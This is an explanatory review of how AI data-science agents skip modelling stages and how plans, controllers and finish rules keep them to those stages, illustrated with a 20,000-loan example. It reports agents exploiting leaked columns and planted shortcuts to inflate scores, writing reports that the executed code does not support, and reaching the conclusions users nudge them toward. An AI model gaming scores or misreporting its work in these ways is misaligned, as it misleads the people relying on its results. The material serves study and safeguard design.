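# Holding AI data-science agents to required stages: plans, permitted skips and audit trails

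## The stages of predictive modelling and what goes wrong when an agent skips one

Predictive modelling uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate the outcomes of new ones. Banks use it to judge which borrowers will default, and hospitals use it to judge which patients are in danger. The past cases are usually stored in a table, with one row per case and one column per fact. A statistician or data scientist used to write the code that turned this table into a model. A data-science agent can now do this from a short request. The agent is a large language model that analyses data or builds models by writing and running code, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

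The agent works in a loop. The language model writes a piece of code (the action), an ordinary program runs it, and the output, such as a table of averages or an error message, goes back to the model as an observation. The model then writes the next piece. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, represents a whole job as a sequence (a₁, o₁, D₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R. Each a is an action, each o an observation and each D the state of the data after the action; R is the final product, such as a report or a trained model. The observation is only a partial view of the data. For example, an agent that has loaded thousands of rows may have printed only the column names and the first five rows.

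### Six stages, with 20,000 loans as the example

Suppose a lender gives an agent a table of 20,000 past loans and asks for a model that predicts default. For each loan, the table records what the applicant stated, what the credit bureau reported and how the loan ended. To do this well, the agent has to go through six stages.

1. Define the target. The agent settles what counts as default (say, 90 days without a payment in the first two years), when the model will make its prediction, and how to measure success. This protects against a good model of the wrong thing. It also decides which columns the model may use, since that depends on the moment of prediction.
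2. Check the data. The agent looks for missing values, duplicate rows, impossible amounts and columns that nobody could have filled in at the moment of prediction.
3. Split the data. The agent sets 1,000 loans apart as the test set and keeps 19,000 for building the model. A model can memorise the loans it learns from, so its score on those loans reveals little about new ones.
4. Fit and compare models. The agent tries several models on the 19,000 loans and compares them on a portion that it holds back for the purpose, the validation set. This protects against settling for the first model that runs, and it leaves the test set untouched.
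5. Assess once on the test set. The agent runs the chosen model, and no other, on the 1,000 test loans. The result estimates how the model will do on new applicants, free of any influence from the earlier choices.
6. Report. The agent states what the model predicts, how well, with what uncertainty and for which borrowers. Without the last point somebody may apply a model of consumer loans to small businesses.

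Other papers divide the work into different stages. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 45 agents by six broader stages, from understanding the business to monitoring the model in use. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that work on tables, uses eight, including planning and code repair. Tsymbalov and colleagues also removed stages one at a time to see what each contributes. Removing the separate stage for deriving new columns hardly changed quality, because the agents did that work while modelling. Removing data inspection lowered quality by 0.065 when the order of stages was fixed and by 0.084 when the agent chose the order, on a scale where 0 is a trivial model and 1 a strong reference model.

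### A column from after the default

When a borrower defaults, the lender's staff add the sum recovered, the collection fee and the date of the last payment to the loan's record. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) identifies all of these among the 145 columns published by the American platform LendingClub, and removes them before modelling. An agent that skips the data check leaves them in. The model then learns to predict default from the presence of a recovery payment, and its score jumps. The recovery column is empty for new applicants, so the model fails when the lender uses it to assess them.

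This is data leakage, which means building or choosing a model with information that would not be available in real use or that belongs to the final test. In *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be on loans from the European platform Bondora. They used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 46 columns available at application gave an AUC of 0.768, while 30 columns from after the outcome gave 1.000.

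Automatic screening is a weak substitute for the check. Liashkov and colleagues earlier dropped any column that reached an AUC above 0.95 on its own. On the Bondora table, that rule catches only one of the 31 columns recorded after the outcome, and the other 30 together predict default perfectly. They now ask whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. The agent cannot tell this from the data alone, so it needs documentation or a person who knows how the table was compiled. Column names can also mislead. In a table of American small-business loans, the length of the loan partly reveals the outcome, although it sounds like something fixed at the start. Loans whose length is a multiple of twelve months defaulted in 3.6% of cases and the rest in 87.7%, because the round figures belong to loans that ran their full term.

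There is evidence that agents skip this stage, and that their designers sometimes tell them to. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that most of the agents studied are explicitly told to avoid exploratory data analysis, the usual name for a first look at the data. Checking the data also offers no protection if the results don't affect the model. The researchers gave two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, a deliberately misleading analysis and concluded from their scores that neither made meaningful use of it.

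Problems can also start a stage earlier, when the target doesn't specify when the prediction is made. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict deaths in hospital from synthetic records that included facts from after admission, such as the length of the stay. Agents built on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each used such columns in all ten runs when told only to maximise the score, but in none when told to predict at admission and use nothing later. A chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the columns even without that instruction. The sample is small, with ten runs per condition on one artificial task, but it suggests that current models can exclude later information when told to. An instruction has not always been enough. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents on somewhat older models exploited planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and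 a warning in the prompt lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

### The best of ten models

The test set can inflate a score even when every column is legitimate. Suppose the agent skips the validation set, fits ten models and compares them directly on the 1,000 test loans. Suppose also that all ten are equally good: each would classify 80% of an endless supply of new loans correctly. On any particular 1,000 loans a model will do a little better or worse than 80% by luck. The standard error, the typical size of that luck, is

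√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = √0.00016 ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

The agent then keeps the model with the highest score, which is to say the luckiest one. If the ten models' errors are independent, their scores behave roughly like ten separate draws from a normal distribution. According to a University of Washington table, the largest of ten such draws lies on average 1.539 standard errors above the mean. The expected excess is therefore

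1.539 × 1.265 ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The agent reports an accuracy of about 81.9% for a model that is right 80% of the time. In the pooled data of Liashkov and colleagues, 22.8% of cases end in default, and at that rate a rule that predicts repayment for everybody is right 77.2% of the time. The model's real advantage over that rule is 2.8 points, but the lender would think it was 4.7 points from the agent's report.

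This calculation overstates the excess if the ten scores aren't independent. Models that learn from the same loans tend to misjudge the same applicants, and luck that raises all ten scores equally gives no model an advantage over the others. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 1.4 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.6 points at 0.9.

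*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect on 2,047 real datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by an average of 0.040 over a configuration picked at random, and raised it in 92% of the datasets. Part of this gain is real, because the winner is often a better model; on datasets cut to 10,000 rows the gap was still 0.039. The gain from choosing among ten random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a randomised algorithm, is closer to pure luck, and it fell from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.005 at 10,000. The danger is therefore greatest when data are scarce.

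The remedy takes one extra step. The agent picks the model that scores best on the validation loans, then runs only that model on the test loans. The test result still has a standard error of 1.3 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Agents have a particular reason to make the mistake of choosing a model by its test score. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) gives a typical short program that splits a table, trains two models and shows the test score of each, which encourages the user to choose the model with the higher score. Roth argues that language models write such code because most of the examples they learned from do the same. Scikit-learn, the widely used Python library in the example, does not prevent this, although software safeguards against it exist.

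### How common leakage is

People made these mistakes long before agents did. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 published papers with leakage in 17 fields. They have since kept a running table on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The table, last updated in May 2024, shows 648 affected papers in 30 fields, based on 41 papers that found errors.

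The figure cannot be used as a rate because the list includes only reviews that found leakage. In individual reviews, the share of affected papers can be very high, such as 156 of 171 in law and 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology. Leakage also changed conclusions. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected four studies that had predicted civil wars with complex models, the models' apparent advantage over logistic regression, a decades-old method, disappeared.

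### Why the failure is silent

A Python program stops when it meets a misspelt column name, but not when an agent uses a column recorded after the loan default or uses test scores to choose between models, because both are valid operations. Zhou and colleagues call it a silent failure when an agent finishes a task without an explicit error but the output is wrong or incomplete. In the loan example, the mistake is in the data state D, but the observation o returned to the language model is a higher score. The agent was looking for a higher score, so it has no reason to go back and look for a mistake.

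In a sound-recognition task described in *AdaPRA* (2026), an agent's code built file paths that did not exist, so every test recording loaded as silence, and the agent submitted the label "unknown" for all 158,538 of them. Its log contained no sign of trouble. In work with tables, a wrong filter or grouping can go unnoticed in the same way. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that trial accounts had been left out, when the query that ran had included them. *DSAEval* (2026) also found final reports that the executed code did not support.

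Leakage can be hard to spot from the score alone. An AUC of 1.000 on the Bondora loans would make an alert reader suspicious. But in the records of 430,731 real hospital admissions that Bao and colleagues also used, leaked columns raised the AUC by only 0.07. Someone who saw only the AUC could easily take that gain for good modelling, although a measure that concentrates on the rare patients who die rose by 0.38.

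### What makes a stage mandatory

A stage is mandatory if the agent must complete it, or an authorised person must openly waive it, before the work counts as finished. The reason for requiring a stage can be statistical. For example, an accuracy figure is a sound estimate for new borrowers only if the test loans were not used to build or choose the model. A manager may decide to use a model without this test, but its score is still not a sound estimate.

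The evidence does not support every textbook rule equally, though. Textbooks warn against rescaling columns before the split because the test rows then influence the scale, but Roth found that this and similar mistakes barely changed the AUC. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, likewise traced the largest and most consistent inflation to procedures that use the outcomes or reuse the test rows. The case for strictness is strongest for the data check, the split and the single final assessment.

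An organisation's policy can make further stages mandatory. Tsymbalov and colleagues point out that companies have their own validation rules and columns that a model may not use. A lender might require a second person to approve the definition of default, which an agent cannot infer from the table. A law or a supervisor's rule may also require a stage, most often documentation, whether or not it improves the model.

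There are three main views on how to make an agent complete these stages. The first is to let the agent choose their order, within a framework that Zhou and colleagues call "not a rigid pipeline", so that it can return to the data check when a later result looks odd. The second is to fix the order with a controller, which is ordinary software that runs outside the language model and decides which action may come next. Rahman and colleagues consider predefined pipelines useful where reproducibility is critical. The third, which Roth develops, is to check what each stage produces and refuse invalid operations, such as a second assessment on the same test set. The disagreement is about four questions: whether agents follow written plans, how much a fixed order reduces quality and flexibility, who may skip a required stage, and what can be proved from a record of the work.

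## The case for letting the agent choose and revise its own steps

The first view is that an agent should choose its steps as it goes, because what it learns along the way can change what it should do next. With the American small-business loans, for example, an agent could easily pass the loan-length column in the data check and notice the leak only after fitting a model that depends heavily on that column. The sensible next step is to go back to the data check, drop the column and fit the model again. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that the best next step depends on the results of earlier steps, so nobody can write out the whole sequence in advance. A designer can allow a fixed sequence to return to earlier steps, but only for problems the designer foresaw.

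Agents' early plans sometimes fail. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 104 questions that each required data from several databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, got 57% right on a single attempt. A language model classified a sample of the wrong answers and attributed 31% to plans that would have failed even if carried out perfectly, and most of the rest to faulty code. A second model put the share of bad plans at 42%, so the figure is rough. According to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, an agent would often commit to a plan at the outset and keep following it when the data showed that it was wrong.

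Data questions also rarely have a single correct analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a study in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran et al. gave that dataset and two others to agents for a total of 4,946 runs, and had another language model audit each run for errors of method. Among the 3,303 runs that passed, the agents still disagreed about the size of the effects and sometimes about their direction. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when the researchers sorted 1,120 items from the runs into a fixed list of analytic choices, about a third did not fit. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

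This is a good argument against prescribing how an agent carries out each stage, but a much weaker one against requiring the stages themselves. For example, two analysts who disagree about which columns to include can still both hold out a test set.

This freedom is also risky, because an agent that can choose among many defensible analyses can pick the one that gives the answer somebody wants. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to look for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs explored different analyses of the same data and often reported opposite conclusions.

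### Discipline without a fixed order

Defenders of this view do not propose that the agent should do as it likes. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent with perfect tools and reasoning can still produce wrong answers silently if no workflow guides it. They distinguish the workflow, which is the path the agent actually takes through a task, from the workflow harness, the structure that governs how the agent builds, monitors and revises that path. An ordinary workflow scheduler such as Airflow runs a graph of tasks that a developer has specified. A harness leaves the tasks open and supplies five activities:

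- perception, or finding out what the data contain
- planning
- execution
- verification of intermediate results
- repair, which can mean returning to an earlier sound state of the data

Zhou and colleagues also call these activities stages, but they differ from the six stages of the loan example. An agent might perceive, plan, execute, verify and repair several times within the data check alone, and again while fitting models. The harness therefore encourages checking throughout the work but does not guarantee that any particular check takes place.

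The survey describes shortcomings in current harnesses. An agent may be unsure what a column means when it first inspects the table, but later steps usually treat its best guess as a fact. Agents also tend to guess when a request is ambiguous, because they have no disciplined way to decide when they may assume something and when they must ask. A lender who requests a model of "default" could get one that defines it as 30 days without payment or as 90, and the code would run either way.

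### DS-STAR: add a step, judge, extend or cut back

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, give a clear example of a plan that grows as the agent works. Several language-model components share the job:

1. An analyser writes and runs a short script for each data file, and keeps the output as a description of the file.
2. A planner reads the request and the descriptions, and proposes a single first step, such as loading a table.
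3. A coder turns the plan so far into a program, which the system runs.
4. A verifier reads the request, the plan, the program and its output, and judges whether the plan is sufficient to answer the request.
5. If it is not, a router decides whether the plan is incomplete or mistaken. For an incomplete plan, the planner adds a step. If a step is mistaken, the system deletes it and everything after it, and the planner continues from there.

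The loop ends when the verifier's check passes or after 20 rounds. The system deletes a bad step instead of fixing it because revised steps tended to be overcomplicated and the router often rejected them again.

Nam and colleagues measured how DS-STAR performed with parts removed on the hard questions of DABStep, a payments-data benchmark from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face. The full system answered 45.24% correctly. Accuracy fell to 39.95% without the router, when the planner could only add steps, and to 34.66% when the planner wrote the whole plan at once and the only check was whether the code ran. These scores support revising a plan as results come in. But the largest drop, to 26.98%, came from removing the file descriptions. DS-STAR always inspects the files first, whatever the request, so the part of this flexible design that contributed most to accuracy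 in these tests is a compulsory stage.

The scores are outdated. They date from 2025 and were obtained with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system in *Data Agents* (2026) has since reached 50.79%, and Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has closed its validated ranking to new entries ahead of a second version. The scores are also weak evidence about predictive modelling. Of the 332 hard questions used in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), 294 concern fees, and the benchmark only checks whether the final answer is correct.

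In modelling, cutting back a plan would create a problem that does not arise with payment fees. Suppose a step scores a model on the 1,000 test loans and the router rejects that step. The system deletes the step, but the planner still receives the latest output, including the test score, when it writes the replacement. The test loans have now influenced the choice of model, and after several rounds the lender is back to picking the luckiest of ten. Bertran and colleagues mention the underlying theory, which is that repeated interaction with the same data can produce overfitting even when every step looks sound. A revisable plan therefore needs a safeguard for the test set that revisions cannot remove.

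### DatawiseAgent: fixed alternation, open content

*DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the control into software. Its agent works in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. A state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states, determines what kind of action the agent takes next.

A user's instruction puts the agent into the execution state, where it writes text and code a little at a time and sees the output. After finishing a subtask, it enters the planning state, where it can go on to the next subtask, go back and try the last one differently, or stop. If the code fails, the software sends the agent to a debugging state and then to a filtering state, where it rewrites the repaired code without the failed attempts. It then resumes where it would have been without the error. A cap on the number of moves prevents endless loops.

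This state machine is a controller as defined here, but none of its states is a data check, a data split or a final assessment, so the agent can follow every rule and still choose a model by its test score.

Planning helped the agent finish its tasks. You et al. ran it with GPT-4o mini on 74 prediction competitions from the website Kaggle, and it completed 98.64% of them. Without the planning state, it completed 77.03%, and its overall performance score fell from 46.61 to 38.35. Newer models have overtaken the ones in this 2025 test. The competitions also came with a task description and separate training and test files, so the test did not measure whether the agent would define a target or split the data unprompted.

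Working in small steps is not always better. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program for each question, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used many small commands. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at a total cost of $484, compared with 48% and $705 for Claude. The agents also differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of working style.

An agent that is free to inspect the data may not look hard enough, which is a more serious difficulty for the first view. Ma and colleagues corrupted the column that links two tables in one dataset. Agents given a hint about the corruption investigated it at length, but without the hint they made fewer tool calls, never discovered the corruption and returned the wrong answer.

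### Learning which steps to leave out

If the value of a step depends on what has happened so far, a system might learn when to omit it. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LW2S. Its main workflow has a planner, two executors that each attempt the task, a verifier that checks the attempts, and a summariser that writes the final answer.

Records of complete runs cannot show what would have happened without the verifier. The researchers therefore run each training task in full and then again with one component left out. If R_full is the score of the complete run and R_skip the score of the shortened one, they label the omission safe when

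R_skip ≥ R_full.

A logistic regression model learns to predict this label from the task and the outputs so far, including whether the two executors agree. The researchers use separate runs to set how confident the prediction must be before the system may skip a step. Some skips must also satisfy a fixed rule. In programming tasks, for example, the system may skip the verifier only if both executors' programs pass the visible tests. If it can't skip the verifier, the system runs it and then considers skipping the summariser.

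Xu and colleagues tested LW2S on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, using two small language models. It used 8.6% to 31.2% fewer tokens (units of text that a model processes) than the full workflow, and its overall accuracy was never lower. On one set of mathematics problems accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.4%, which can happen because a later component sometimes spoils a correct answer. The fixed rules mattered, because always skipping the verifier on one set of 100 programming tasks lowered the pass rate from 63% to 61%. In two of those tasks, both executors had written the same faulty code, which the verifier would have repaired.

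All of these tasks have an answer that a program can mark, and "safe" means only that the mark does not fall. This definition does not work for the stages that matter most in predictive modelling, such as the final assessment. The agent has already chosen its model by then, and running the model on the 1,000 test loans does not change its predictions. R_skip therefore equals R_full on every task, and a system that saves tokens would learn to always skip the assessment. The lender would get the same model without a sound estimate of how good it is.

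The data check would rate even worse if the score came from the same flawed table. On the Bondora loans, removing the columns recorded after the outcome lowers the AUC, so skipping the check would count as an improvement under the LW2S criterion. The method is useful for trimming redundant work, such as a second summary, but the designer has to decide beforehand which stages it may never cut.

### Stage instructions in the prompt

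The easiest way to impose some discipline on an agent that chooses its own steps is to put advice about each stage into its prompt. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested advice written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model produced one instruction file, or skill, for each of four kinds of work, and nobody edited the files. Each contained a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang compared agents given only the task with agents also given the full file or one of three shortened versions, which kept the procedure but dropped the examples, the notes or both. Testing 56 tasks under these five conditions, with nine model configurations and three repetitions, took 7,560 runs.

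The instructions made no reliable difference. Average pass rates in the five conditions ranged from 67.3% to 68.5%, and the rate was slightly higher with the bare task (68.3%) than with the full file (67.5%). The full file made the input about four and a half times as long. As a control, Huang used a file of the same length and format about setting up office supplies.

| Kind of work | Task only | Full instructions | Office-supplies file |
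|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 88.9% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Reporting | 97.6% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Data preparation | 57.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% |

The models extracted data and wrote reports well without advice, so there was little room for advice to improve that work. They mostly failed at statistical analysis with or without it.

The advice may have done harm in data preparation. In one task, the user asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying the previous value, and the output followed the notes. Such conflicts probably don't fully explain the lower pass rate, because the irrelevant file lowered it almost as much. The drop was also small in absolute terms, a net eight of 126 combinations of task and model. Adding a sentence saying that the task overrides the instructions raised the pass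 rate only to 51.6%.

Huang's test did not cover agents like DS-STAR, because the models answered in a single attempt and could not run code or revise their work. The test is also limited by the age of its models, most of which are from 2025 or earlier. Huang cites an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which instructions curated by people raised performance by 16.2 percentage points, so the results are not evidence against written guidance in general.

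The results suggest that a general guide to a stage, written before anyone has seen the task, is a poor way to make an agent do that stage properly. A precise instruction about the task can work better, as the one about the moment of prediction did in the hospital experiment by Bao and colleagues. But somebody had to know that the timing mattered, and the model can still ignore an instruction in a prompt.

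## The case for fixing the order of stages in software

A language model can fail to follow an instruction because it samples every output, including its choice of what to do next, from a probability distribution. In an ordinary program, a loop set to repeat eight times always does so. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for a fixed order on this difference. It divides an agent's work into judgement and sequencing. Language models are good at judgement, such as writing code or summarising a text, where many outputs are acceptable. Sequencing, such as looping, branching and stopping, must happen exactly as specified, which programming languages already ensure.

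The usual agent design leaves both to the model. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) found this design in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. Qi and colleagues give the example of a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and produces a report. An agent that directs itself may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, all of which a three-line loop avoids.

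They therefore want ordinary code to hold the order and to call the model inside each stage. For the loan model, such a program might look like this:

```
target      = agent("define default and the moment of prediction", loans)
columns     = agent("check the data and list the usable columns", loans, target)
build, test = split(loans, test_rows=1000)
model       = agent("fit and compare models", build, columns, target)
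score       = assess(model, test, target)
report      = agent("write the report", model, score)
```

Each call to `agent` starts a data-science agent that can take any steps until it returns a result, but it cannot choose which line runs next. The split and the final assessment do not use a language model. The program doesn't control what happens inside a call, so an agent can still do work meant for a later stage. During the data check, for example, the agent has all 20,000 loans and could already fit a model to them.

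Qi and colleagues limit their claim to work with a known structure. They accept that putting a model in charge may work better for open-ended research whose stages nobody can write down.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

If an agent makes n decisions about order during a job and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. With 50 decisions, this is 61% at p = 0.99, 95% at p = 0.999 and 99.5% at p = 0.9999. Qi and colleagues use this kind of compounding to argue that a stronger model makes fewer errors per step but can never guarantee a correct run.

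They are right about the guarantee, but failures can become rare under the same formula. The formula also counts every slip as final, but an agent that notices a missing data check can go back and do it. A lender might reasonably accept one faulty job in 200 if something later caught the fault.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much a fixed order helps with different models. In its system, an expert writes the procedure as a program, called a blueprint, and the program calls the model only at set points. Qiu, Ye and colleagues tested the system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must plan a trip that stays within a budget, meets the user's wishes and follows common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The table shows the percentage of trips that met every requirement. ReAct is a simple loop in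 which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and ATLAS is a team of agents that relies on prompts.

| Model | ReAct | ATLAS | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.82 | not tested | 34.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.41 | 18.00 | 35.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.50 | 35.00 | 40.00 |

The blueprint scored highest with all three models. It beat ReAct by at least 20 points with each, but its lead over ATLAS was 17.56 points with Claude and only 5.00 with Gemini. A well-organised system of prompts can therefore perform nearly as well as a fixed program if the model is good enough at following it.

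The blueprint still led after Qiu and colleagues put the benchmark's rules, which the blueprint already contained, into the prompts of three rival systems. On 100 tasks, the blueprint scored 37.20 and the best of these rivals scored 24.50. This suggests that the lead didn't come only from having the rules, and it supports the researchers' argument that preventing a system from breaking a rule is different from telling it the rule.

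However, the published figures are not fully consistent. Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 trips, but also report that only 54.44% of the trips were free of such violations, which implies more than 450. The direction of the results is more credible than their size. The blueprint also did slightly worse than ATLAS on users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, with 38.89% of its trips meeting all of them against 42.00%. Qiu and colleagues explain that they had concentrated the blueprint on implicit rules, and code can enforce only the rules written into it.

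All three models are now old, and newer evidence suggests that the benefit shrinks. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that once their largest model could reason before each turn, blocking wrong actions was no longer significantly better than telling the agent the status of the requested step. However, Qi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks with their design, compared with 72.1% alone, in three areas of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. They compared whole systems, so the fixed order may not account for all of the difference.

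Better models make fewer mistakes, which weakens one argument for fixing the order of stages in software. The other argument still holds, because software can guarantee that no required stage is skipped, even when the model is good. The value of that guarantee depends on how much harm a single skipped stage would do.

### The plan as a graph

A controller needs the plan in a form that software can check. The usual choice is a directed graph, which has three parts:

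- a set V of stages
- a set E of arrows, where an arrow from u to v means that stage v requires stage u
- a status s for each stage, which can be blocked, ready, done or waived

The arrows must not form a circle, because none of the stages in the circle could ever start.

Only the stages that are part of the delegated work belong in this graph. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes these from stages that an agent introduces to organise itself. Stages are only a matter of organisation if a different arrangement would complete the request just as well. It matters to the lender that the final assessment comes after the choice of model, but not whether the agent tries a decision tree before or after a logistic regression.

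Two rules turn the graph into something a controller can enforce:

1. The start rule: a stage may start only when all its prerequisites are done. In symbols, v may start if s(u) = done for every arrow (u, v) in E.
2. The finish rule: the work may finish only when every mandatory stage is done or waived. In symbols, s(m) must be done or waived for every mandatory stage m.

Suppose all six stages of the loan example are mandatory and each requires the one before it. The agent has defined default as 90 days without a payment. It then skips ahead and tries to fit a model to the whole table. At that moment the plan looks like this:

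| Stage | Requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | nothing | done |
| Check the data | target | ready |
| Split the data | data check | blocked |
| Fit and compare models | split | blocked |
| Assess once on the test set | chosen model | blocked |
| Report | assessment | blocked |

The controller blocks the code because the split is not done. The agent receives the reason as its next observation: fitting requires the split, and the split requires the data check. The agent then checks the data and finds the columns for recovered sums and collection fees. Once it saves a list of usable columns, the controller marks the data check as done and the split becomes ready.

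The agent sets aside 1,000 loans, compares ten models on a validation set and picks the best. It then announces that the job is complete and gives the validation accuracy as the result. The start rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't trying to start anything. Under the finish rule, the controller refuses to close the job because the assessment and the report are not done.

This example assumes that the controller can detect when code fits a model. That is easy if the agent has to call a named tool for each stage, but hard if it can run any Python code. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to match each request to a step in the plan, and a wrong match can make the controller reject a correct action.

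If an authorised person waives the data check, the start rule as written would block the split forever, because the split depends on a check that will never be done. The waiver must therefore also remove the arrow from the data check to the split. The graph that Zhang and colleagues use has an operation for removing an arrow.

### What refusal cannot do

A controller can block an agent's action, but it cannot make the agent perform one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect can therefore enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose every violation becomes certain at a definite moment. A daily limit on transfers is a safety property because the transfer that exceeds the limit breaks the rule immediately.

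Ray gives the example that no such gate can enforce a rule requiring every payment to be eventually followed by a confirmation. However long the gate waits after a payment, the confirmation may still come. Blocking the payment would prevent an unconfirmed payment, but it would also stop an agent that was about to confirm.

A rule that the agent must eventually assess its chosen model has the same form. An agent that never runs the assessment does not violate the start rule, and the controller has no definite moment at which to intervene. The finish rule solves this by requiring the assessment before the agent finishes, so the controller can block any attempt to finish without it.

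The agent may still never assess the model, but the lender will then see that the job has failed to finish. Without the fixed order, the lender would receive a finished model with a stage missing and, as the loan example showed, nothing in the output would reveal the omission.

Blocking an agent's bad actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even when controls intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions. Those figures concern dangerous actions, not skipped stages, but the same limit applies, since an agent that is prevented from skipping a stage may still do the work incorrectly.

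Commercial software already supports both kinds of refusal. Claude Code, a coding agent, lets developers attach hooks, small programs that run at set moments. In an example from Anthropic, a hook checks a command before it runs and blocks it because it would delete files. Claude Code then shows the model the reason. Another hook runs when the agent tries to stop. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic tells developers to make sure that this hook does not keep the agent running indefinitely. A finish rule therefore needs a limit on time or attempts, after which the controller ends the job and records it as unfinished.

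Finishing a job must also have consequences outside the agent's conversation. If an employee of the lender can copy the fitted model from the agent's folder and use it, it makes little difference that the job is still open. The lender's production system would have to accept models only from finished jobs. *Work Agents* gives a similar example, in which a correct forecast cannot take effect until somebody has given a required approval. It also describes CXBench, a customer-service benchmark that counts a run as a false pass if it reaches the right result without a required disclosure or consent.

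### From fixed phases to permitted detours

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024), an early data-science system, fixed the order of stages completely. It worked through Kaggle competitions in six phases: understanding the background, a first exploration of the data, cleaning, a deeper exploration, deriving new columns, and finally building, validating and applying a model. In each phase, language-model agents planned the work, wrote the code and reviewed it. The code also had to pass unit tests, small programs that each check a specific property of the result, such as whether missing values remain after cleaning. The system could attempt each phase up to three times and debug the code up to five times per attempt. If all three attempts failed, the run counted as a failure.

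On four competitions, the system completed 85% of runs with the tests and 10% without them, although the order of phases was the same. A fixed order was therefore far from enough by itself. Li and colleagues explain that hidden errors from one phase build up in the next, so the fact that code runs without crashing is a poor reason to move on. The experiment used GPT-4o, and newer models need less help to produce working code. But a controller that marks a stage as done whenever its code runs will still accept a useless data check.

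Newer tools let developers write their own graphs. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes several, including LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework. They all fix the steps and the connections between them, because an agent following free-form instructions may loop, skip a required step or act too early. A fixed graph can still include choices and loops. In *XFlow* (2026), for example, a developer specifies that a draft goes to review if it is ready and back to drafting if it isn't. The language model can influence whether the draft counts as ready, but it can't send the work anywhere else.

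A graph can also contain stages that run only when needed. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) presents a system for developing financial strategies in which the language model has five activities. One of these, repair, runs only if there is an authorised route back. Checks outside the model determine whether its output may advance.

Qiu and colleagues give an example of a start rule in daily use at Alibaba. When a Java program runs out of memory, an engineer may need a copy of the memory's contents, but making the copy briefly freezes the program. The blueprint blocks the copy until the machine has stopped serving customers. Copies from machines still in service had caused about six incidents a quarter, and the number fell to zero after the company added the rule. This before-and-after comparison was not a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the result believable.

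A completely fixed path would be awkward in a conversation, where people change their minds. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead lists what each step requires. To book a hospital appointment, the agent must check the hospital, the department and the available times, in that order, before it registers the patient. If the user switches to another hospital halfway through, the agent can check the new one and continue. It can also answer an unrelated question along the way. But if the user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before the agent has registered the patient, the software blocks the answer.

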